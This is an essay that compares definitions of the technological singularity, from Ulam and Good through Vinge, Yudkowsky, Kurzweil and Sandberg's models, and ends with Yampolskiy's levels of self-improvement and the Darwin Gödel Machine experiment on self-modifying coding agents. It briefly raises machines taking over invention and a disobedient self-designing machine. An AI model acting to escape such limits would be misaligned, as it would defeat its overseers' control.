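# Machine self-improvement and human-produced technology in definitions of the technological singularity

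## What people have meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothesised break in history caused by technology. Writers agree on little beyond that. Some place the break at the point when machines take over designing better machines. Others place it where technical change becomes extremely fast, or where people can no longer foresee what comes next. Most histories of the idea start with a sentence in an obituary.

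John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and build some of the first computers, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann* (1958), his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. He did not elaborate, and the sentence closes a paragraph otherwise about von Neumann's worry that civilisation might one day value abstract science less. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, so the word "singularity" may have been either man's.

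Ulam does not mention who produces the accelerating technology, and his sentence makes sense without intelligent machines. Von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), published two years before his death, suggests that he had people in mind, or at least that he did not need machines to make the argument. He wrote that technological evolution was "still accelerating" and that the world was running out of room for it. Cheaper energy, better means of control and faster communications had let industry, armies and states operate on an ever larger scale, now close to the size of the earth. He explained that human reaction times and habits set the duration of most activities, so faster technology spread them over more territory without shortening them much. He wrote that "nobody can say" how the resulting crisis would end.

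The idea of acceleration was already old by then. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of long-range technological prediction, goes back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. Later retellings of von Neumann's remark tend to add to it. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, for instance, credits him with first conceiving of a point past which humanity can neither predict nor control technology. Ulam's sentence mentions acceleration and a break but makes no claim about prediction.

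### Four terms

Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also raises the ability to make further improvements. A child who learns to read, for example, can use that skill to learn others and to get better at reading. Writers on AI usually have a narrower case in mind. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes people designing an AI that can improve its own design, after which the improved system produces further improved systems.

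An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a better one. The statistician I. J. Good published the argument for it in 1965. Self-improvement need not lead to an explosion. A machine that improves itself might set off a long run of further gains or only a short one, just as an infection spreads through a town if each case causes, on average, more than one new case, and dies out if each causes fewer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, defines the explosion by its speed, as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years' worth of AI progress into months or less.

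Superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. A pocket calculator is not superintelligent, even though it does long division better than any person, because it can only do arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, which appears in Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012), includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields. Bostrom deliberately left open whether such a mind would be one computer, a network of computers, brain tissue grown in a laboratory, or something else.

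Intelligence amplification means raising human ability with tools, interfaces or biology, rather than building a separate machine mind. Pencil and paper, for example, let most people multiply two four-digit numbers, which few can do in their heads. More ambitious proposals involve connecting brains to computers or altering the brain itself. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that the public debate constantly confuses a singularity of artificial minds with a singularity of amplified humans, although many people regard the first as a mortal threat and the second as salvation. Amplified humans also make it hard to sort technology into human-made and machine-made, because they are neither machines nor ordinary people.

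### Yudkowsky's three schools

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine senses of the word "singularity", ranging from exponential growth to the point where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. One sense, progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, had almost no defenders, but Sandberg thought that the word's mathematical sound had led critics to assume that everyone meant this and to dismiss the subject as unphysical. He found three main groups among the nine, and traced the grouping to Bostrom in 1998 and to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

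Later writers usually repeat Yudkowsky's division of ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim". He set it out in a short essay (2007) for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded and which was then called the Singularity Institute.

He called the first school accelerating change, and named the inventor Ray Kurzweil among its advocates. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because technology helps produce more technology, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones. If so, a forecaster can extend the curves to predict with fair precision when a given technology, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

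The event horizon school takes its name from the boundary around a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Yudkowsky associated the school with the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress up to now, and that technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, making the future different in kind and not just better equipped. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, arguing that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. The label is loose, since Vinge's well-known 1993 article mentions neither black holes nor event horizons, as a commenter pointed out on *FAI FAQ draft*, an introductory text posted for criticism. In 1983, however,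 Vinge had compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, in a passage that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* quotes.

Yudkowsky placed himself, along with Good, in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that produces smarter minds creates a feedback loop in which those minds produce better technology of the same sort. He did not restrict this to machines. He thought people with brain–computer interfaces would probably use their greater intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. According to the strong claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it. Progress would then move at the speed of transistors rather than human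 neurons, which would remove the limit von Neumann identified in 1955, human reaction time.

Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Danaylov reports him more broadly as having found many of the definitions mutually incompatible, and this has become the usual summary of the essay. Yudkowsky's example uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A forecaster who extends today's version of the law to 2099, past the point at which machines become smarter than people, contradicts the strong event horizon claim by trying to outguess a superhuman mind. The forecast also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, since smarter minds working at electronic speed would outpace the old curve. Yudkowsky does not spell out how the event horizon and intelligence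 explosion claims conflict with each other, but a confident forecast of a climb to superintelligence is itself a prediction about what lies past the horizon.

He also doesn't explain why the core claims fit together. Presumably accelerating technology would supply the means of improving minds, and the improved minds would keep up the acceleration and make the future strange. A person can believe all of this consistently, but the schools conflict over how to date the singularity. The accelerating-change school does so by extending a smooth curve, but if either of the other strong claims is true, the curve is no guide to what happens once superhuman minds exist.

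### What marks the break

The three schools make arguments about what will happen, whereas a definition only has to specify what would count as the singularity. The schools suggest three ways to define it.

Some definitions are based on pace and place the singularity at the point when technical change becomes extremely fast, whoever causes it. These belong to the accelerating change school, and Kurzweil's is the best known. Similarly, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the singularity as the continuation of an acceleration that has run through all of biological evolution and then through industry. Other definitions are based on the limits of prediction and place the singularity at the point when people can no longer foresee what follows. The event horizon school defines it this way, as does much of the press now. A third kind is based on who produces the technology and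 places the singularity at the point when machines or superhuman minds, rather than ordinary people, drive technical progress. This kind naturally fits the intelligence explosion school. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a similar definition, in which AI systems that reach the human level would themselves be able to develop systems that surpass it.

The definitions fit the schools only roughly. In Vinge's account, the future becomes unpredictable only because something other than a human brain has begun to make it. Sandberg words the same category more broadly, so that rapid change alone could make the future unpredictable. Chan and colleagues use a definition that requires AI to drive the change and the change to be very fast. Eden went furthest in combining the ideas, concluding that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century includes acceleration,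 discontinuity and superintelligence.

Even if Eden is right that everything would arrive together, the choice of definition matters, because authors who expect several developments to arrive together may not accept each one alone as the singularity. Sandberg had earlier warned against conflating elements that "likely (but not necessarily) occur in parallel", which he thought caused much of the confusion.

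Suppose governments train and fund ten times as many scientists as they do now, and within a decade those scientists achieve what would otherwise have taken a century, including cures for most cancers, cheap fusion power, and a town on Mars. Computers still only calculate and store data as they did in 2000, and people come up with all the ideas and designs.

This decade is a singularity if the term is defined by the pace of change. Kurzweil's wording, as Danaylov gives it, requires change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, with no condition on who does the work. The decade does not count if the term is defined by who produces the change, and a second such decade would not count either. The futurist Michael Anissimov, whom Danaylov also quotes, made this exclusion explicit when he listed what the original concept leaves out: "No human-driven progress." If the term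 is defined by a limit on prediction, it is unclear whether the decade counts. Hardly anyone in the first year could have described the tenth, which is enough if speed alone can create that limit. It is not enough if the limit requires a mind that people cannot outguess, because the story contains no such mind.

Conversely, machines could take over the design of new technology one task after another without speeding up progress, if they were cheaper than the staff they replaced but no faster. Sandberg discusses a similar simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays at a constant level $X$ and machine intelligence grows linearly from a low start, $Y(t) = a + bt$. The machines catch up at $t = (X - a)/b$ and stay ahead from then on, although nothing has accelerated. Sandberg calls this a "linear singularity". Machines taking over at the old rate of progress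 would not be a singularity if the definition depends on pace, but it would be one under the plain definition based on who produces the technology, because people no longer drive progress. Some definitions based on the producer also include a condition about speed, however. Anissimov would have to reject this case too, because he required a greater-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress, and it would fall outside the definition that Chan and colleagues use for an intelligence explosion.

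Real disputes now depend on such differences. Several heads of AI companies declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close, but they used the word for different positions, as Shivam observed in *AI singularity explained*.

Whether a person or a machine designed something may be a matter of degree, as speed and foresight are, so the definition by producer may be harder to apply than it looks. Chan and colleagues note that better computer chips have for years powered better tools for designing chips, with people involved in the process, and that an intelligence explosion might differ in how much the machines contribute to the next generation. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft* says more bluntly that people have not designed computers on their own for decades. It is unclear whether anyone can draw a line between human and machine production that is sharp enough to define an event and,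 if so, whether anyone can forecast when the world will cross it.

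## Definitions that turn on who or what drives progress

If the singularity is the point where people stop driving technical progress, something else has to take over, and there has to be a reason to expect that it will. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the reason that later writers repeat, although he never used the word "singularity". Chalmers (2010), in the philosophical paper *The Singularity*, credits him with the basic argument, which takes up three sentences of Good's long paper. Much of the rest of Good's paper is about how the brain stores and recalls meaning, because he thought people would have to understand human thought better before they could design the first ultraintelligent machine.

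### From human designers to machine designers

Spelled out, the three sentences contain five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
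5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, so long as it is docile enough to explain how to control it.

The second step moves the work from people to machines. The first step compares abilities in general, and it would hold even if people used the machine only to prove theorems and write plays. Once the machine is also better at designing machines, people are no longer the best available designers of its successor. The rest of the argument depends only on this ability, so the definition requires more than the argument uses. A machine that was superb at designing machines and hopeless at poetry would be enough, unless good design needs a broad mind. Imagination is the obvious thing a narrow machine might lack. In a line that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reprints, Good gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy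 for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination.

The third step is about what the machine *could* do, but the fourth follows only if somebody sets it to work or it sets itself to work. Vinge (1993) argues in *Technological Singularity* that somebody would, because each advance in automation brings such a great economic, military and even artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. This makes the missing premise plausible, but not logically necessary. Good's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, since people might still make inventions they no longer *need* to make, just as they still play chess. The proviso about docility, which Sandberg and Danaylov both omit when they quote the passage, affects whether people stay safe and get the benefit. It doesn't affect who does the designing, since a disobedient machine that designed its successors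 would have taken over production as fully as an obedient one.

The third step also has a weakness. Good compares the machine with any one person, but no one person builds a computer. A machine slightly better than the best engineer alive might still produce worse designs than a company of ten thousand engineers, and it has to outperform the company that built it to improve on its own design. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) avoid this problem by requiring systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". Another solution is to run many copies of the machine. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, whose model Sandberg describes, pointed out that the high cost of training a machine matters less once its owners can copy it. Ten thousand copies of a machine slightly better than the best engineer make a formidable company, though they may all share the same blind spots.

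Even a designer better than all of humanity may not be able to improve on itself, because the method used to build it might not be able to produce anything better. Human parents, for example, regularly produce minds of about human intelligence, but being clever does not give them a way to make each generation cleverer than the last. The LessWrong Wiki notes that Chalmers's version of the argument relies on an "extensibility method", a way of making minds that can go on to yield better ones. Good assumed such a method without saying so. He also assumed that each improvement would leave room for the next, which critics dispute by pointing to diminishing returns.

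Designing a machine is only part of producing it. Someone also has to mine the metal, run the factory and find out by experiment which designs work. Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine might leave the building to human technicians. Machines would then have taken over invention, which is all that Good claimed, while people still made every part. A definition based on who produces technology therefore needs to specify whether "produce" means inventing or physically making, and in nearly all such definitions it means inventing.

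### Superhuman people

Good wrote only about machines, while Vinge included any intelligence that exceeds the human level. Vinge identified the singularity with "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence". He treated faster progress as a consequence of this event, not as part of its definition: "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will be much more rapid." He compared this to evolution. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tries everything out in the real world, whereas people can run the trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials faster still would be as far from people as people are from animals.

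Vinge also considered something very like the decade of frantic human invention described earlier and explicitly excluded it. He thought that von Neumann, in the conversation Ulam reported, had been "thinking of normal progress", whereas for Vinge superhumanity was the essence of the singularity. Without it there would be only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also imagined how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. Some very powerful computers would remain, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age, but progress would end.

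He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between computers and people becomes so close that the users themselves "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent".
- Biological science improves the human intellect.

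Only the first of these leaves people out. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route than artificial intelligence alone. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind, so building on that mind should be simpler than understanding it and then building one from scratch.

Suppose the fourth route succeeds, and a woman whose parents had her genes altered designs an engine that no unaltered person could have designed. By ordinary standards the engine is human-produced, because its designer is human. But it is not human-produced if the term means within the reach of ordinary human ability, which is the standard Vinge's definition uses. He made this clearer in a later talk, where the essential change is the development of creativity and intellect that "surpasses present-day humans" (Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating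 Change 2005*). Because the comparison is with people alive now, their own descendants could meet this standard, and a singularity in Vinge's sense could happen while every designer in the world was still human.

This standard avoids arguments over who is a person, but people can still disagree about how much ability is enough. In 1993 Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. If a person with a workstation counts as superhuman, the singularity had already happened when he described it. He obviously didn't think so, and his use of the word "reasonably" in the third route shows that he left the threshold to judgement.

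Groups are a bigger problem for the definition. When Vinge argued in the 2005 talk for spreading intelligence amplification widely, he remarked that "humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". I think he was right, in the sense that no single person could have produced modern medicine. But then greater-than-human intelligence has been driving progress for as long as people have shared what they know, and the definition doesn't identify a break. He could reply that a society isn't an entity with a mind of its own, which is presumably why the network in his second route has to "wake up". That reply depends heavily on what counts as waking up, and he gives no test for it.

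### Excluding people, and excluding everything else

In *Why Confuse or Dilute a Perfectly Good Concept*, an article Danaylov quotes, Anissimov said that the original definition centres on a greater-than-human intelligence accelerating progress. He excluded human-driven progress, life extension, biotechnology and nanotechnology in general, and flying cars.

Anissimov's account of the history is about half right. The definition he describes is close to Vinge's, and Vinge did insist on superhuman minds. But Ulam's earlier sentence doesn't mention them, and Vinge treated acceleration as something that follows the singularity, whereas Anissimov made it part of the definition. A superhuman mind that invented things at the old rate would satisfy Vinge's definition but not Anissimov's.

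Anissimov's exclusion of human-driven progress can also conflict with his requirement that a greater-than-human intelligence accelerate progress. If surgeons or geneticists raised some engineers above the ordinary human level, and those engineers then accelerated progress, they would meet the requirement but still be human. He probably meant ordinary humans when he wrote "human". Danaylov notes that Anissimov had defined the singularity as transhuman intelligence in an earlier article, and the phrase "biotechnology in general" seems to allow for biotechnology that makes people smarter. Read this way, Anissimov's definition draws the same line as Vinge's and adds a condition about speed.

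Singularity Utopia (2013), in *Singularity Defined and Refined*, objected to Anissimov's appeal to the "original documents" because the meanings of words change and nobody has the authority to fix them. This is a fair point, but in the same article Singularity Utopia complains that Singularity University, by describing the singularity as dramatic technological change, has led people to think that products like the iPhone mean it has already happened. Anissimov worried about the same dilution, and the complaint makes sense only if some definitions are worse than others. The better argument for his exclusion is practical, because a definition that admits any rapid change will admit many things, and people will argue over whether each was dramatic enough.

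The futurist John Smart came closest to making the absence of people the test for a singularity, though his published definitions vary. Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, defined it as the point where the rate of technological change becomes "effectively instantaneous" from the viewpoint of present-day biological humans. A page from the foundation he led, Accelerating Change 2004's *What is the "Technological Singularity"?* (2004), added that the change would become "human-surpassing". The version that Danaylov quotes has three alternatives: technological change becomes "fully autonomous in its self-development", it surpasses humans in mental complexity, or its self-improvement becomes effectively instantaneous from the human point of view. Smart expected that if only one of these happened at first, the others would soon follow.

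The first alternative is the only definition discussed so far that is purely about machines replacing people. It doesn't require great intelligence or speed, so a fairly stupid technology that sustained and improved itself without help would qualify, as plants do in a sense. Smart had long been interested in this idea, which he called "computational autonomy". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor John M. Smart* describes it as machine learning that is independent of humans.

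Joining the alternatives with "or" makes the definition easy to satisfy, but it also makes the date depend on a prediction. If autonomy came in one decade and superhuman complexity two centuries later, Smart's wording would place the singularity in the first decade, and his expectation that the rest would follow soon would have been wrong. Autonomy is also a matter of degree. Accelerating Change 2004 claims that each generation of computers has been more independent of people than the last in reproducing its own complexity, and adds "however defined". The word "fully" sets the threshold at one end of that scale. This makes the threshold clear but perhaps impossible to meet in practice, because the technology would not qualify if even one person still had to approve the final drawings.

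### When people merge with their machines

Kurzweil, by contrast, defines the singularity by the pace of progress, so his definition doesn't need to distinguish progress driven by machines from progress driven by people. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes a passage from *The Singularity Is Near* in which he describes what is accelerating as "our human-created technology". He expects artificial intelligence to match people and then far exceed them, but he also expects people to join with it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by doing so.

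If people and machines merge in this way, their contributions to any later invention would be hard to separate. Accelerating Change 2004 reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning, predicting that "the singularity will be us". Vinge's third route also involves a union of people and computers, but he can still date the singularity to the point when the combined mind first exceeds the ordinary human level. Kurzweil dates it by the pace of change, so he does not need to say when the designers stopped being ordinary people.

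The "we" in the forecast assumes that the merged mind would still count as human, though. By Kurzweil's own figure, a person's biological brain would supply about a billionth of that mind's effective intelligence. One could call the mind human because a person grew into it and remembers doing so. One could equally call it a machine with a small biological part. Neither description changes what the mind can do or how quickly it works, so someone who cares mainly about pace can leave the question open.

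Kurzweil's theory of history points the same way. Sandberg sets out his "law of accelerating returns", on which evolution uses the methods that one stage has produced to create the next, so that the whole process speeds up. Biological evolution is one such process, and technology continues it after a species capable of making tools appears. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the speed of technological growth $V$ is proportional to the world's total knowledge $W$, and knowledge grows in proportion to that speed:

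$$V(t) = c_1 W(t), \qquad W'(t) = c_2 V(t)$$

Together, these equations give $W'(t) = c_1 c_2 W(t)$, which is ordinary exponential growth. They have no term for people or machines, so they would be the same if all the knowledge were in libraries and all the researchers were human, or if every researcher were a computer.

### Better tools and better minds

Sandberg's list of nine meanings has separate entries for two ideas that people often confuse. "Self-improving technology" means that better technology lets its makers develop further technology faster. An "intelligence explosion" means that smarter systems improve themselves and so produce still more intelligence, in a strong feedback loop. For example, a better microscope can help biologists discover something that leads to a better microscope, which is the first kind of feedback. The second kind requires the system being improved to do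 the research itself.

The rest of his list helps show how much people who use the word care about who or what produces the progress. Besides the intelligence explosion, only the emergence of superintelligence requires a new kind of mind. Two other meanings allow for such minds without requiring them. One is a prediction horizon, which rapid change alone might also cause, and the other is a phase transition to some new form of organisation, such as artificial intelligence succeeding humanity. The remaining five concern growth or complexity, whoever is responsible: accelerating change, self-improving technology, a crisis brought on by rising complexity, an inflection point where acceleration turns into slowing, and infinite progress.

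An economic model by Michael Kremer shows how far self-improving technology can go with no machine minds at all. Sandberg puts it in this category. In the model, more people means more inventors, and each inventor builds on existing technology $A$, so technology improves at a rate proportional to both technology and population $L$. Economic output depends on the two together, and the population always grows until there is just enough output for everyone to survive:

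$$A'(t) = B\,L(t)A(t), \qquad Y(t) = Y_0\,[A(t)L(t)]^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{Y(t)}{L(t)} = \text{constant}$$

Here $B$ is a constant and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The three conditions together imply

$$L'(t) = \frac{B(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,L(t)^2$$

so that a population twice as large adds four times as many people a year. Growth of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date. No real population could do that, and the world's population stopped following such a curve around 1970. But for as long as the model holds, progress explodes because people invent things that feed more people, who then invent more.

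The roboticist Hans Moravec built a model on Vinge's ideas in which it matters a great deal who does the research. In Sandberg's account, computer performance rises exponentially with the world's knowledge $X$, so performance is $e^X$. If a fixed number of people do all the research without help, knowledge grows at a constant rate, $X'(t) = 1$, and computers improve exponentially as Moore's law describes. If computers do the research, knowledge grows as fast as they can work, $X'(t) = e^{X(t)}$, and it becomes infinite at a finite time. Moravec also tried adding the two together:

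$$X'(t) = 1 + e^{X(t)}, \qquad X(t) = \log\frac{1}{e^{-t}-1}$$

where $t$ is negative and the infinite point comes at $t = 0$. The combined model has an interesting consequence that Sandberg does not mention. The machines' part of the growth in knowledge is $e^X/(1+e^X)$, and substituting the solution for $X$ reduces this to $e^t$. If unaided people would double computer performance every two years, machines contribute about 3 per cent of the growth ten years before the end, 25 per cent four years before it and 50 per cent two years before it. They reach 100 per cent only at the infinite point itself, so nothing marks a change of hands on the way up. One could of course pick the halfway point, but one could as easily pick nine tenths. I wouldn't put any weight on the dates, since Moravec himself thought that letting performance rise exponentially with knowledge was probably far too optimistic.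 He found, however, that several more cautious assumptions still gave an infinite result.

In Kremer's model, people cause an explosion because their population grows as technology improves. Unaided people do not cause one in Moravec's model, where the population stays the same size. The outcome in both models therefore depends on whether progress produces more or faster researchers, not on whether the researchers are people or machines. Machines matter because people can copy them and speed them up much more quickly than they can raise children. Solomonoff's model adds humans and AI together into one "effective" community of computer scientists.

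That may also explain why Sandberg's paper, which labels each of its models with the meanings of "singularity" that it fits, labels none of them an intelligence explosion. Even the section on Vinge and Moravec lacks that label, though Sandberg calls Vinge's reasoning there a restatement of Good's. Its labels are accelerating change, self-improving technology and infinite progress. Equations for the feedback tend not to distinguish better tools from better minds, even though the distinction is clear enough in words.

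### Four test cases

Four imaginary cases help distinguish the definitions. In each, the arrangement described has become the normal way of producing new technology.

- **Human-made nanotechnology.** Ordinary engineers, who use computers only to calculate, learn to build things molecule by molecule. Within ten years industry, medicine and daily life have changed beyond recognition.
- **Fast uploaded minds.** Engineers scan their own brains and run the copies as software. The copies are no cleverer than the originals but think a million times faster, so that a year's thinking takes about half a minute.
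- **A person with a brain implant.** The implant makes her a better designer than anybody without one. She works at ordinary human speed, and progress goes only a little faster than before.
- **A slow machine that designs its successor.** It is about as clever as a competent engineer. It spends thirty years designing a slightly better machine without any human help, and the new machine then takes another thirty years to do the same.

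| Definition | Human-made nanotechnology | Fast uploaded minds | Person with an implant | Slow machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine designs better ones | No | Unclear: they are faster but no cleverer | No: she is not a machine | No: it is not ultraintelligent |
| Vinge: technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | No | Yes, in a weak sense | Yes, if her advantage is large enough | No |
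| Anissimov: greater-than-human intelligence accelerates progress | No | Yes, unless they count as ordinary humans | Yes, unless she counts as an ordinary human | No |
| Smart: full autonomy, superhuman complexity or near-instant change | No: fast, but far from instant | Yes: near-instant change | Unclear: a better designer may not be a more complex mind | Yes: full autonomy |
| Kurzweil: change fast and deep enough to transform human life | Yes | Yes | No: too slow | No: too slow |
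| Sandberg's self-improving technology | Yes, if it speeds up further research | Yes, if they build faster computers to run on | Yes, if implants speed up work on better implants | No: the successor is no faster |
| Sandberg's intelligence explosion | No | Only if they also make themselves smarter | Only if each implant leads quickly to a better one | No: the feedback is too weak |

The nanotechnology case separates the kinds of definition most clearly, much as the decade of human invention did earlier, so asking a writer about it is a reasonable way to find out which kind they are using.

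Uploaded minds are harder to classify. Vinge would call them "weakly superhuman", his term for a mind that differs from a human one only in speed. He doubted that speed alone amounts to much, and asked whether a dog's mind that ran for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. But a good engineer could achieve a great deal in a thousand years. Sandberg reports the economist Robin Hanson's argument that software copies of human brains would multiply until the cost of hardware stopped them, and that the economy would grow very fast as a result. It is much less clear whether humans or machines would deserve the credit. Suppose an engineer starts a design, has her brain scanned, and her copy finishes the design using an idea she had before the scan. Anyone who classes the copy as a machine has to say that the design changed from human-produced to machine-produced halfway through,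 although the same train of thought produced all of it. If the copy is a person, then people are still driving progress, at a million times the old speed. Muehlhauser and Salamon's phrase "biological humanity" excludes the copies, but Good's and Anissimov's wording leaves open whether they count as people or machines.

Whether the woman with the implant qualifies depends mostly on how able she has become, and for Anissimov also on whether an enhanced person still counts as an ordinary one. Only Good excludes her simply because she isn't a machine. It is a little strange that only Smart's first alternative counts the slow machine, since that machine takes people out of the process altogether, which is what a definition by producer seems to be about. The other producer definitions require a mind better than a human one, whether or not people have been replaced, and all but Good's would accept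 a sufficiently improved human.

Smart's verdict on the slow machine depends on how strictly we read "without any human help". People built the first machine in the line, and somebody presumably supplies its electricity. On a strict reading of "fully autonomous", a technician who changes a fuse in the twelfth year postpones the singularity, which is hard to believe.

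## What counts as a machine improving itself

Strictly speaking, the slow machine that spends thirty years designing its successor doesn't improve itself, because it is no cleverer when the new machine starts work than it was before. Most of what people call self-improving AI also involves one system making or tuning another, and the two may be closely or very loosely linked. Whether machines are driving the progress depends partly on what counts as part of the "self", because anything outside it has to come from another source, usually people.

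### Three levels

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted software into three levels.

Self-modification can change a program's code without making the program any better. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves so that antivirus software will not recognise them, but the new code does the same thing as the old.

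Self-improvement makes a program better at its task. Yampolskiy gives the genetic algorithm as one example. It produces many variants of a solution, scores them on a fixed test and makes new variants from the best. A program can tune its own settings this way. The gains usually shrink once it has found the easy ones, and the underlying method stays the same.

Recursive self-improvement requires a program that "gets better at getting better". Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015, so he compared two hypothetical programs. One buys more memory, which makes it faster but no better at improving itself. The other engineers a faster kind of memory, and it could qualify if that memory helps with its next piece of engineering.

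Running a program on itself isn't enough to count as self-improvement. Yampolskiy describes a compiler that rewrites programs to make them faster, and that somebody then runs on its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, for a combined gain of about 24 per cent ($1.20 \times 1.03$), after which the gains soon fall to zero. The compiler now works faster, but it still has only the optimization methods it started with, and it has already applied them to itself.

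Yampolskiy adds that a truly recursive system would in theory escape diminishing returns, and its improvements would grow over time. The definition is better without this condition, because a system is still getting better at improving itself if its improvements help it make further ones, even if those are smaller.

### The identity problem

A program that improves itself recursively may replace most of its code in each generation. Yampolskiy asks what the "self" is in that case, if it isn't the code. He suggests avoiding the question by reading RSI, the usual abbreviation for recursive self-improvement, as "recursive source-code improvement". The program would then be trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

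The problem also underlies his informal proof that deliberate recursive self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The original program did the rewriting, so it could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. Either the new program is the same program as the old one and has not become more capable, or it is a different program and nothing has improved *itself*.

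The first half of the dilemma confuses two senses of "can". A woman who knows no Russian cannot translate Tolstoy today, but she could learn Russian and then do it, and learning it would still improve her. The second half is harder to answer. Sharing a goal does not make two programs the same program, since rival companies can both write programs whose goal is to win at chess. Descent is a better link, because the old version made the new one. But descent also links parents to their children, and we don't normally think that parents improve themselves by having a clever child.

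Whether the designer and the result are the same machine hardly matters for the singularity, because Good's argument needs only machines that design better machines. How much one includes in the self matters much more. People supply nearly everything a single program depends on, whereas a whole industry supplies nearly everything itself but includes a great many people.

### One program rewriting its code

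The purest version of the idea is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would make it more successful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs cannot be found in practice. For instance, an extra testing tool may help one coding program and confuse another. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore uses trial and error instead of proof.

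It starts with one coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it read, write and run code. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
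2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, fifty more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

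Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, where agents have to fix problems in existing software. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some of the changes were simple, such as learning to edit part of a file without replacing all of it, or to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best.

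Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. Its gains came early and then tapered off. The comparison is the best evidence that the system reaches Yampolskiy's third level, because the improved agents evidently made better changes than the original agent would have. It doesn't show that progress sped up, since steady progress would also have outperformed a version that stalled.

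The language model never changed, so all the gains came from the code around it. When Zhang and colleagues moved the best agent from the SWE-bench run to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent, against 19.0 per cent for the starting agent on the same model. On OpenAI's o3-mini the figures were 33.0 and 23.0 per cent. The improvements carried over to both models, but their size depended on the model, which the system could not alter. It also could not alter the tests, the archive or the rules for choosing parents. Yampolskiy reports the term "bounded autonomy" for a system that, like this one, may not modify some of its own parts.

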